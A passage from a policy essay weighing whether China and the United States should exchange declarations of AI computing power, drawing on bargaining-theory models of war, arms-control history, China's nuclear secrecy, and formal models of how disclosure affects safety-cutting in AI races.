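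China also could not easily change the overall balance through sabotage. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100e, less than a tenth of what the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025. China would have to destroy six-sevenths of American compute to turn a ratio of 7 to 1 into parity. Sabotage is a much more plausible way to interrupt one project than to close the national gap.

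### What China could do, and what it would cost

Cyber sabotage is the least costly option. Attackers could corrupt training data, damage software or interfere with a site's cooling, possibly without being identified. In the worked example, sabotage that cost 0.1 would be worthwhile if it delayed the leading state by just one year. But American developers keep copies of their work and can move it to other sites. The United States could also retaliate with its own sabotage, and China would have fewer spare chips to help it recover.

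Pressure on Taiwan would affect far more computing power. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's, whereas SMIC makes Huawei's chips on the mainland. If sales of AI compute double every nine months, sales over the next nine months will equal all previous sales. A nine-month blockade could therefore prevent the world from gaining about as much compute as it now has, and most of that new compute would have gone to the United States. The United States would keep its existing lead, but the lead would grow more slowly.

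The economic damage would fall heavily on China. Epoch AI modelled a Taiwan shock and a wider separation of the US and Chinese economies by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It found China 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. This exposure is a strong deterrent if Beijing cares mainly about prosperity, but a weaker one if Beijing thinks its survival depends on slowing American AI, because a blockade could harm China's economy more than America's and still harm America's AI programme more than China's.

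A blockade could also lead to war with the United States, so Beijing might prefer something smaller, such as inspecting ships bound for Taiwan. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, notes that even a limited shift in power can prompt a limited strike, and that a state seeking preventive war may try to provoke its rival into starting it. A dispute over inspections could give Beijing a chance to do this, but it would also leave Washington to decide how far the confrontation went.

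Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Taiwan's disputed status caused tension long before AI chips mattered, so it would be hard to tell whether Beijing was acting on a compute declaration. The evidence would have to come from timing, such as a sudden rise in Chinese pressure on the island after the figures appeared, with no change in Taiwanese politics or American arms sales.

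Export bans on minerals are easier to start and stop. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which manufacturers use in electronics. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and announced broad controls on rare earths in October 2025, then suspended both the following month under a trade truce. Beijing seems to value the bans mainly as bargaining tools. A long ban would encourage other countries to open their own mines and refineries, and would probably raise the cost of American data centres before it reduced their number.

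These costs make it unlikely that a declaration alone would provoke an open preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they consider an attack more likely if one side's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves rapidly. A count of chips would not reveal whether this was happening.

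### Preventive moves by the United States

The leading state can also fear decline. In the worked example, the United States would win with probability 0.6 now, so fighting would yield 5.5. If it expected its chance to fall below 0.55, a drop of more than 5 percentage points, fighting would be worth more than waiting. The trailing state can tolerate a drop of about 7 points because it has less to lose and a one-year concession would offset more of its loss.

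A Chinese declaration could make Washington fear losing its lead if it revealed a hidden cluster or unexpectedly fast growth at Huawei. Given the current outlook, a declaration would more likely confirm that the American lead was growing, which would remove the reason to attack. In either case, Washington's most likely preventive measure would be tighter export controls.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. They did not, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. An attack then would have been much less dangerous than one on Chinese data centres today, because the United States was far stronger than China and China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. US restraint in that case weakens the claim that a superpower can be expected to sabotage any project that threatens its lead.

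Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, gives a reason why a state that fears decline may not need to attack. A rising state with hostile aims wants to appear friendly until it is strong enough to act. If the declining state partly contains it, the rising state gains less from pretending, so its friendly gestures become better evidence of what it wants. Moderate export controls could serve this purpose for Washington if it came to fear a Chinese advance. They would also make a costly act of openness by Beijing more convincing.

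The leading state could reduce the danger by giving away some of its advantage. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, partly to avoid preventive war. Selling chips to China would be a similar concession. But Beijing has been reluctant to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which does not suggest that it sees its position as collapsing.

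## Why the trailing state might withhold its figures, and what it might accept

The arguments about calm, catch-up spending and preventive attack all depend on Beijing handing over a roughly accurate figure. It may prefer to give a false one, or none. An exchange would then not reveal the true gap, and it would not matter whether revealing it would calm or inflame the rivalry.

### An American guess at Chinese strategy

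Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS paper on the two countries' accelerators, expects China to hide both its weaknesses and its strengths. If Washington cannot see how many working chips Chinese factories make, it cannot tell how well its export controls work. Nor will it react to a large new cluster before the cluster is ready if it cannot see it. Harithas suggests that China could put such clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use looks normal, and that Americans might learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late.

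The electricity would be easy to hide at an aluminium smelter. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws roughly 770 megawatts, while 100,000 H100s and their cooling need about 150. But the chips would also need rows of fans and chillers, which a smelter has little use for. Epoch AI's analysts counted such equipment at Horinger.

Harithas, an American analyst, inferred all this by imagining himself as a Chinese planner. He cites no Chinese document that sets out such a policy. He also suspects that China's official target of 300 exaflops for its national computing network by 2025 was "a calculated feint", ambitious enough to signal intent but too small to alarm Washington.

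Chinese sources fit his account only in part. Xinhua has since reported 2,185 exaflops of AI capacity, seven times the old target. Some of the difference may come from a change in numerical precision, but a government that wanted to look weak would hardly advertise such a total. DeepSeek and Tencent have said publicly that they are short of computing power, which a policy of hiding weakness would presumably have prevented. But because Xinhua didn't state the precision, Beijing can take credit at home for fast growth while revealing little abroad. The omission may be deliberate, or it may be careless reporting for readers who don't care about precision.

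### Why rivals keep each other guessing

Beijing would have reasons for secrecy even if it were no more inclined to deceive than other governments. In Fearon's model of war, governments already know things their rivals do not. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask why governments would create such secrets. In their models, two states begin with no private information. Each invests in military capacity and then bargains with the other. If bargaining fails, they fight a war whose outcome depends on both investments. Across a large class of these models, each state has an incentive to keep its rival uncertain of its exact strength, even though the uncertainty creates a risk of war.

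To see why, suppose each state always bought a predictable quantity of arms. Neither would doubt the other's strength, so they would settle peacefully. But either could then secretly buy less, save the money and still get the settlement its full strength would have earned. Its rival would expect this and bargain harder, so predictable purchases cannot last.

Beijing would still have the same incentive after a compute declaration. It could reveal its present stock honestly and still want to conceal what it bought next. If China's capacity kept growing at the 177 per cent a year that Xinhua reports, the declared chips would make up only 36 per cent of that capacity a year later.

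According to a well-known objection, secrecy cannot work at all. If a state could easily prove its strength, the strongest states would do so to win better terms. The next strongest would follow, to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones, and so on down the line, until silence was proof of weakness. Economists call this unravelling. On this reasoning, Washington would infer from a Chinese refusal to declare that China had few chips.

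Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, accepts that states can often prove their strength easily. In 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations. But a rival that learns how strong a state is can adjust its plans accordingly. Strong states may therefore stay silent to keep their advantage, and weak states can then stay silent without revealing their weakness. *Conceal or Reveal?*, in *International Security*, similarly predicts that states will be more willing to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and the rival has few countermeasures. Smuggling routes fall well short of the second condition, because Washington can try to close a route as soon as it knows about it.

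### Doubt as a deterrent

A rival's uncertainty may also protect a weak state. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Inspectors could easily and reliably establish whether it has. The big power's leader may be a dove, who would not attack even an unarmed rival; a hawk, who would attack even an armed one; or an opportunist, who would attack only an unarmed one.

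A simplified example shows how doubt deters the opportunist. Suppose he gains 10 by attacking an unarmed rival and loses 40 by attacking an armed one. If p is the probability that the rival is armed, attacking pays only when:

10 × (1 − p) > 40 × p

This holds when p is below 0.2. If one small power in four is armed, the opportunist leaves all of them alone, including the three that are unarmed. Inspections would expose those three to attack, so they would want weapons. In the range of costs that Baliga and Sjöström study, a small power always tries to arm under full disclosure, but may not try if ambiguity protects it. When weapons are expensive enough, but not so expensive that nobody would buy them, ambiguity reduces arming so much that even the opportunist prefers it to inspections.

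An armed state may also refuse inspection. In the model, some small powers might pass their weapons to terrorists, and a state that volunteers proof of its weapons risks being taken for one of them. Such refusals also stop the unravelling. Similarly, if Beijing revealed a secret cluster of 500,000 H100e, it would prove its strength, but Washington would ask what the cluster was for.

Ambiguity can still hurt the small power, because some leaders will attack an armed state that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed.

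The model fits chips less well than weapons. China already has a nuclear deterrent, so the "attack" is more likely to be an export control or an act of sabotage. Washington gives up relatively little by imposing export controls, and many of their supporters would want them whatever China's total was. In the model's terms these people are hawks, who are not deterred by doubt about that total. Such doubt can influence officials who favour controls only if they think the controls will work. If the White House overestimated Huawei's output when it approved the H200 sales, American uncertainty about Huawei helped China get chips more than an accurate declaration would have.

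### When inspection exposes weakness

Baliga and Sjöström use Saddam Hussein as an example of deterrence by doubt, since he refused to dispel suspicions about weapons he no longer had. Coe and Vaynman (2019) dispute this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Citing work by political scientist Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared being overthrown. Inspectors needed access to Iraq's Special Security Office because it had hidden the weapons programmes, but the office also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to remove him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

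Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from this problem. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors the promise. The monitoring has to be good enough to make secret cheating unattractive, which requires:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in one period, τ the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of the attempt. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, which is the most the cheat can lose. G is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. The faster a state could arm in secret, the larger the share of attempts its rival must detect. If δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 5 and k is 0.1, that share is about 10 per cent when λ is 0.1, but 56 per cent when λ is 0.3.

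But close monitoring also reveals things that would help the rival in a conflict. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, so the other state will refuse access. An agreement is possible only if one side needs less monitoring than the other can safely allow.

Britain faced this problem between the world wars. In 1932 the Admiralty advised against inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If the shortages had become known, France might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help it against Germany. A Chinese ministry could reason the same way if it knew that the country's chip stock was near the low end of foreign estimates.

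China would gain even less from openness if it made a declaration only to build confidence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts exposure because the deal saves both sides the cost of arming. A declaration without limits saves neither side money, but it still reveals information.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this reasoning to American and Chinese data centres, using the example of an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Monitors checking the declarations could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work, because one cluster may serve companies, spies and soldiers. He adds that the leading state might also refuse if it expected a lead in AI to become permanent and did not want to warn its rival.

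Attitudes to secrecy can change. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades but accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had decided the army's secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence. The negotiators also limited what inspections would expose. At one factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor could identify the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

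### China's nuclear numbers

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Chinese officials say the country keeps only the minimum force its security requires and would never use nuclear weapons first. They argue that this openness about intentions matters more than numbers. They also say the United States and Russia, which hold nearly 90 per cent of the world's warheads, should disarm first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly join nuclear talks if the United States came down to China's level.

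Chinese scholars give a more military reason for secrecy. Wu Riqiang, who studies nuclear strategy, has argued that China long relied on "first-strike uncertainty". An enemy that did not know how many missiles China had, or where they were, could never be sure of destroying them all. This uncertainty helps a small force more than a large one.

Without official figures, foreign analysts made their own estimates, some of them alarming. In 2011 a team at Georgetown University led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads in a network of tunnels, when a common estimate was about 240. Beijing did not publish a figure to refute the claim.

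Beijing could easily repeat the argument that the stronger side should go first when the subject is chips. The military argument for secrecy is weaker for chips, because China does not need its data centres to survive a surprise attack in order to deter one. It would have better reason to hide the locations of a few vital clusters than to hide a national total.

Beijing has occasionally compared itself with other states. In 2004 the foreign ministry stated that China had the smallest arsenal of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The statement gave no number, but it implied a ceiling because Britain had already disclosed its number of operational warheads.

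### The supercomputers missing from the Top500

The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. Owners enter voluntarily by running a standard test and submitting the result. China had 228 of the 500 machines in November 2019, 162 in November 2022 and 47 in June 2025. Its most powerful machines were missing. By 2021 outside specialists believed that China had two exascale computers, which can perform a billion billion operations a second, but neither appeared in the ranking.

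The dates support the idea that sanctions led China to withhold its figures, but the link is not simple. In 2015 Washington put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them without a licence. If anything, China then became more open. The following year it entered Sunway TaihuLight, a machine with Chinese-designed processors, in the world supercomputer rankings. The machine took first place, which showed that the restrictions had not stopped China. Washington listed the computer maker Sugon and several related organisations in June 2019, and seven more organisations in April 2021, including the Wuxi centre that runs TaihuLight. China's exascale machines came into use at about the time of the 2021 listings.

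Fear of countermeasures can explain why those two machines were missing from the ranking, whereas a shortage of chips cannot, because the machines existed. Phytium, one of the companies that Washington listed in 2021, had its processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which reportedly stopped taking its orders soon after the listing. A top place in the ranking would have given Washington a reason to ask who had made the chips. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, has also linked the Chinese silence to American sanctions.

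The fall in the number of Chinese entries is harder to explain. Many of the machines were ordinary servers at internet companies, which manufacturers such as Lenovo and Inspur had tested and entered. New machines push the slowest ones off each list, so the Chinese total would have fallen without any withdrawals if few new Chinese machines were entered. Beijing has not explained the change, but the manufacturers may have lost interest, or the internet companies may have had trouble buying chips.

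Chinese scientists kept the exascale machines only partly secret. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation run on the new Sunway system. The team's published results earned prestige without giving foreigners a standard score to compare. Beijing might want a compute declaration to do the same.

### What an honest declaration would cost China

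A single honest total would reveal the rough scale of smuggling, and repeated totals would reveal more. Suppose China declared 3 million H100e in January and 3.6 million in July, and Nvidia and AMD had legally sold it 100,000 in between. If few old chips had gone out of use, Chinese factories and smugglers must have supplied the other 500,000. An analyst with a good estimate of smuggling could subtract it to find China's own production. They could then compare that with what Chinese factories could make from their supplies of wafers and memory, and work out whether wafers or memory was limiting production.

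Washington could then aim its controls at the bottleneck. It could press South Korean suppliers harder if memory was scarce, and restrict repair parts for the factories' machines if they were wasting too many wafers. American officials already try to do this with imperfect estimates. A declaration would show them which measures had worked.

Beijing would struggle to find a safe total to declare. A low one would be evidence that the controls were working and should stay. A high one that included many smuggled chips would bring tighter enforcement, as Hassett has said. Only a high total made up mostly of Chinese chips would help persuade Washington that controls were pointless. Beijing would therefore be tempted to exaggerate Huawei's share, and American officials would have good reason to distrust that figure.

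Chinese scholars already object to how Washington collects information about chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) discusses a draft American rule on worldwide chip exports, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. According to the commentary, buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have had to disclose the purpose of their data centre, the customers renting it and the design of their models, and American officials might have inspected the site. The commentary calls this "largely one-way transparency", because the buyers would have learned nothing comparable about the United States.

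This complaint concerns companies in third countries, and the commentary does not discuss a Chinese declaration, but Beijing could object to making one on similar grounds. Even a strictly mutual exchange would be uneven in practice, because an American total would reveal less new information than a Chinese one.

### Formats that Beijing might accept

Beijing could reduce these drawbacks by limiting what it declares and who sees it, and by asking for something in return. Most of these measures would also make the declaration less convincing.

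| Format | Fear it eases | What it loses in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential instead of public | Embarrassment at home, and pressure from the US Congress for new controls | Independent analysts cannot check it |
| A range instead of an exact number | Exposure of smuggling and of factory output | The true figure may be anywhere in the range |
| A national total instead of a list of sites | Attacks on the most important sites, and tracing of smuggled chips | Inspectors have nothing to visit |
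| In stages instead of all at once | Giving everything away and getting nothing back | The most sensitive chips may stay out of the early stages |
| Paired with a cap on chips | A secret build-up by the other side | A state near its limit has a reason to understate |
| Paired with export relief | Tighter controls as a result of honesty | China has a reason to report whatever earns the relief |
| Paired with a pledge against sabotage | Use of the data to plan an attack | The figures lose little, but nobody can easily verify the pledge |

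A range may be the most useful of these. At the end of 2025 China had openly acquired about 1.2 million H100e. Including smuggled chips, the central estimate was 1.9 million and the high estimate 2.8 million. These figures exclude what Chinese companies rented abroad. If Beijing had declared that it had between 1 and 2 million H100e on its own territory, it would not have admitted to smuggling, because its open purchases alone fell within that range. But if Washington had believed the declaration, its worst-case estimate would have dropped from 2.8 million to 2 million, or by nearly 30 per cent. This works only if the true figure is near the central estimate or below it. If it were 2.8 million, Beijing would have to declare a higher range or lie.

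Washington would need some reason to believe the range. In 2019 researchers at Princeton University proposed a method for declaring nuclear weapons that might help. A state hands over a complete encrypted list of its weapons, which it cannot alter later, and unlocks individual entries as trust grows. Beijing could deposit an encrypted list of its data centres and open a few entries chosen by Washington each year. It would risk being caught if it falsified an entry, but most locations would stay secret. The method would not reveal sites that Beijing left off the list, so American intelligence agencies would still have to look for them.

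Daley wants monitoring systems to have a similar property, which he calls "filterability". They should separate the fact the other side needs from everything else, and let the inspected state check what they recorded and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but notes that it does not show whether a whole system could withstand a hostile government. A neutral inspector who reports only whether the figures are true could also help, though China would remember that the CIA used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy.

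Whether Beijing accepted any of this would probably depend on what it got in return. Permission to buy more H200s looks like a weak offer while Beijing is holding back the ones in Hong Kong. Foreign memory chips or factory equipment would be worth more because they would help Huawei produce more of its own accelerators, which is also why Washington would be least willing to offer them. Washington could more easily promise not to base new controls on the declared figures, though Congress could ignore that promise.

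### Whether the secret is losing its value

If outsiders will soon know China's total AI computing power anyway, Beijing should trade the figure while it is still worth something. Satellites, customs records and American licence applications are gradually revealing some of this information.

In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found around 300 missile silos under construction in three large fields in northern and western China. Beijing had not announced any of the silos. The images revealed the construction but could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles. It is just as hard to see what a data centre is running, and according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* it will become harder when developers start to keep their best models for internal use. Smuggled chips in ordinary offices and the output of Chinese factories are also likely to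 stay hidden for longer than large new sites.

Better surveillance may make Beijing less willing to declare the rest. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technologies such as small satellites and AI do not always make arms control easier, since a state can use the same information to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage. In Daley's example from computing, a national total reveals little by itself, but an analyst could combine it with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and shipping records to work out a developer's schedule. Beijing would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from figures Washington had stored.

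Whether Beijing gains by waiting depends on what it expects its own factories to produce. If it thinks Huawei's output will rise quickly, it can keep quiet now and declare a more impressive total later, when it would have less reason to fear that new export controls could reverse its gains. If it expects foreign memory chips to stay scarce, its position will look no better in two years, and outsiders will know more about it. It would then get the most in return for a confidential range by offering one early, before licence records and satellite images had narrowed the American estimate.

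## What formal models say about revealing a gap

An honest declaration could also change how carefully the two countries develop AI. A developer that believes a rival is close behind may skip safety tests that it would run if it believed the rival could not catch up. Several researchers have modelled this choice mathematically, and they disagree about whether rivals should know each other's position, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a small lead improves the chance of winning and how much a state minds losing.

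### Why more information can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

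The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. Most capability gaps between two teams exceed 1 if μ is 4, but a reckless team can overcome any deficit if μ is 0.5.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
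|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know its own capability may well be ahead, and if it is, cutting corners on safety would only endanger a win it was going to get anyway.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks. A weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, so a reckless team can win only when both teams are weak. When everyone knows both capabilities, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close. As μ grows, close races become rarer, but pairs of weak teams become rarer much faster. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk by three-quarters when capabilities are private and by less than half when they are public.

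The last row of the table is an exception. If both μ and enmity are low, nearly every team is weak enough to take large risks when capabilities are private, and publishing the capabilities makes the race safer.

### Adding luck to the race

In the real world the better-prepared side sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this possibility to the model. Two states have capabilities x₁ and x₂ and choose safety levels s₁ and s₂. Each state's performance is k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is:

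P₁ = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each side has an even chance. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

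Writing η for enmity, the first state's expected payoff is:

s₁ × P₁ + (1 − η) × s₂ × (1 − P₁)

Decisiveness, or how likely a slightly better team is to win, is easy to confuse with enmity, or how much each team minds losing to the other. A race between allies could be highly decisive and still be safe, because neither would mind losing.

A state that lowers its safety a little becomes more likely to win, but its victories become more dangerous. Weighing these effects, two equally capable states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × η), capped at 1. With enmity (η) at 0.9, both take full precautions until m reaches about 2.2, but their safety falls to 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.11 when it is 20. They are safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because neither will risk a disaster for a small improvement in its odds.

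Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions as Armstrong and colleagues:

- With no information, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same safety level.
- With private information, each knows its own capability, and the more capable it is, the more safety it chooses.
- With public information, each knows both capabilities and responds to the gap between them.

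In the model, no information is provably at least as safe as private information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness, m. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer until m reaches about 6, and private information is safer above that. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because cutting corners now gains them little. States that don't know how close they are adjust more slowly.

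The value of 6 is specific to that simulation. As m becomes extremely large, with the same enmity and μ, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent for both private and public information, so secrecy must lose its advantage again. In that limit, secrecy would stay safer if μ were higher, and openness would be safer if μ were lower.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. This seems realistic for AI, since a country that came second would probably still use its system. In all three conditions, the more the loser's choices matter, the higher the risk. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so it takes fewer.

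### What happens when the gap is wide

Public information has a simple solution when m is extremely large. If Δ is the gap in capability, then:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ ÷ η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × min(1, Δ ÷ η)

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake it. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.9, so the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.11. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety to about 0.01, and its victory would then be worth only 0.01. Losing is worth the same to the laggard, because the leader succeeds 11 per cent of the time and the laggard values that success at 0.1. The laggard therefore gains nothing by going faster, but the leader must accept an 89 per cent chance of disaster to hold it off.

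If the gap is 0.9, the leader can choose a safety level of 1. The laggard could overtake only by cutting its own chance of success below 10 per cent, and it would rather lose than do that.

The result is less extreme when luck plays a part. Solving the same model for lower values of m, with enmity still at 0.9, gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness (m) | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
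| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| Extremely large | 89% | 0% |

A wide gap is much safer than a narrow one once decisiveness is moderate or high, but it is perfectly safe only in the limit. When m is 5, the laggard still wins about one race in five, and its safety level is only 0.35. Both states can take full precautions in a close race if luck matters enough, while a state that is far behind has some reason to gamble.

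### A disclosure policy and a single disclosure

The percentages for private and public information are averages over every pair of capabilities that could be drawn at random. They would help a government choose a disclosure policy before it knew who was ahead. The US and Chinese governments already know roughly who has more computing power, so the effect of revealing a wide gap matters more to them than the average.

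At the simulation's values for an extremely decisive race, disclosure has almost no effect on the average risk of disaster, but it can greatly change the risk in a particular race. A leader with a capability of 1.2 that cannot see its rival chooses a safety level of 0.63, so the risk is 37 per cent. If it then learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, the gap is 1 and the risk falls to zero. If it instead learns that its rival's capability is 1.1, the gap is 0.1 and the risk rises to 89 per cent.

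Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in the historical races they discuss. They expect revealing a wide gap to reduce the risks a laggard takes, and revealing a narrow gap to increase them. This favours revealing the American lead if it is as wide as the model requires.

A ratio of 7 to 1 in chips does not show how large the gap is in the model, where a gap of 1 means that the leader could take every precaution and still perform as well as a rival that took none. The gap is therefore the leader's head start divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If they would delay a new system by twelve months and the leader is six months ahead, the gap is 0.5. In an extremely decisive race with enmity at 0.9, the leader's safety level would then be 0.56, and the leader would need to be about eleven months ahead to take full precautions. These numbers are invented, but they show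 why how many months ahead American models are matters more here than the number of chips.

A real declaration would also change less than the model's move from private to public information. In the model's private case, each state knows only the range of capabilities its rival might have. Washington already has estimates of China's computing power, so a declaration would only narrow them.

### When the state behind is the dangerous one

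A wide known gap can also be more dangerous than a tie. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, marked preliminary) models a race that unfolds over time. Each state moves up through three levels of knowledge, partly by luck. At the top level, the technology is safe. Before that, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

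In the model, both states can always see who is ahead, so its results describe the effect of a known gap. The gap is safer than a tie if enmity is moderate or the laggard's existing technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, because the laggard then waits. If enmity is high and the technology is good enough to win with, the laggard uses it immediately, and the gap is more dangerous than a tie.

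This happens because a less knowledgeable state has to take a larger risk to get the same power. In one example, a laggard that uses the best technology it has runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster. If it first caught up with the leader, it could get the same power from a version it understood better, at a risk of 1 per cent.

Stafford and colleagues find that the risk is often lowest when the laggard has almost no chance of winning, and that the laggard becomes more reckless as it begins to catch up. How far behind China is depends on what is measured. If chips decide the race, China may be too far behind for recklessness to help. But its models are much closer to the American ones than its computing power is, which suggests it could still win by hurrying. A compute declaration could therefore lead Washington to think China has almost no chance when it is still a capable rival.

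In their model, small improvements in safety can also make a race more dangerous by leading a cautious state to use a technology it would otherwise have avoided. Talks about testing, which are already part of the US–China dialogue, could therefore increase the danger if they produce only small improvements. In one example with fairly low enmity, the laggard can hold back if its most powerful version carries a risk between about 17 and 20 per cent. Below 17 per cent, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage. Further improvements then reduce the overall risk, but from a higher starting level.

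A newer model gives each government a simpler choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either pauses, which makes its own development safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends on the gap, the winner's advantage, the harm a catastrophe would do and technological uncertainty (σ). In the formula for winning, σ is the inverse of decisiveness (m), so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

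The following results apply their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe costs twice as much as winning is worth:

| Gap | Uncertainty (σ) | What the two states do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the second outcome "Subversion". The leader is confident enough to stop racing, so the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent by racing. Because the laggard usually still loses, the risk of catastrophe is only about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when two equal states race. But the gap also rules out a mutual pause, which would carry no risk. Doubling σ makes a mutual pause possible again, because racing no longer improves the laggard's odds enough to justify the danger.

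They treat the size of the gap as known. They suspect that uncertainty about it would leave more room for a pause, as Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest, but they have not modeled this. If they are right, a declaration could make an agreement to pause harder to reach.

### When a gap leaves room for a pact

The gap also affects whether the leader wants an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a deal in which the leader offers to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader learns something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

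The leader cannot simply pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Once far enough ahead, the leader would no longer fear the laggard's return and would stop paying, so the laggard would refuse the money. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to threaten to return.

In one worked example, both sides prefer a pact only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because it expects to win without giving anything away. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks" effect. It arises when winning matters a great deal and ordinary advances are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. If ordinary advances are worth less, a wide enough gap prevents a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares its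 discoveries to avoid accidents in the laggard's research.

This model also assumes that both states know the gap. But it suggests that if Washington believed China was close and then learned that it was far behind, Washington could lose interest in a deal just as Beijing became willing to accept one.

### What the models leave out

These models mainly concern accidents. In them, a state can harm its rival by building something dangerous, but it cannot bomb a data centre or sabotage a training run. A disclosure that lowers the risk of an accident in these models could still raise the risk of preventive action, which bargaining models of war cover separately.

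Most of these models also treat capability, or the rate at which it grows, as fixed. A state that learns it is behind can become more or less careful, but it can't buy more chips, so the models leave out the catch-up spending that disclosure might cause. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the assumption of fixed capability by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to expand its military budget greatly. That is doubtful for AI, given how quickly both countries are adding chips. The standard contest model behind the discouragement effect does let rivals choose their spending, but it includes no accidents.

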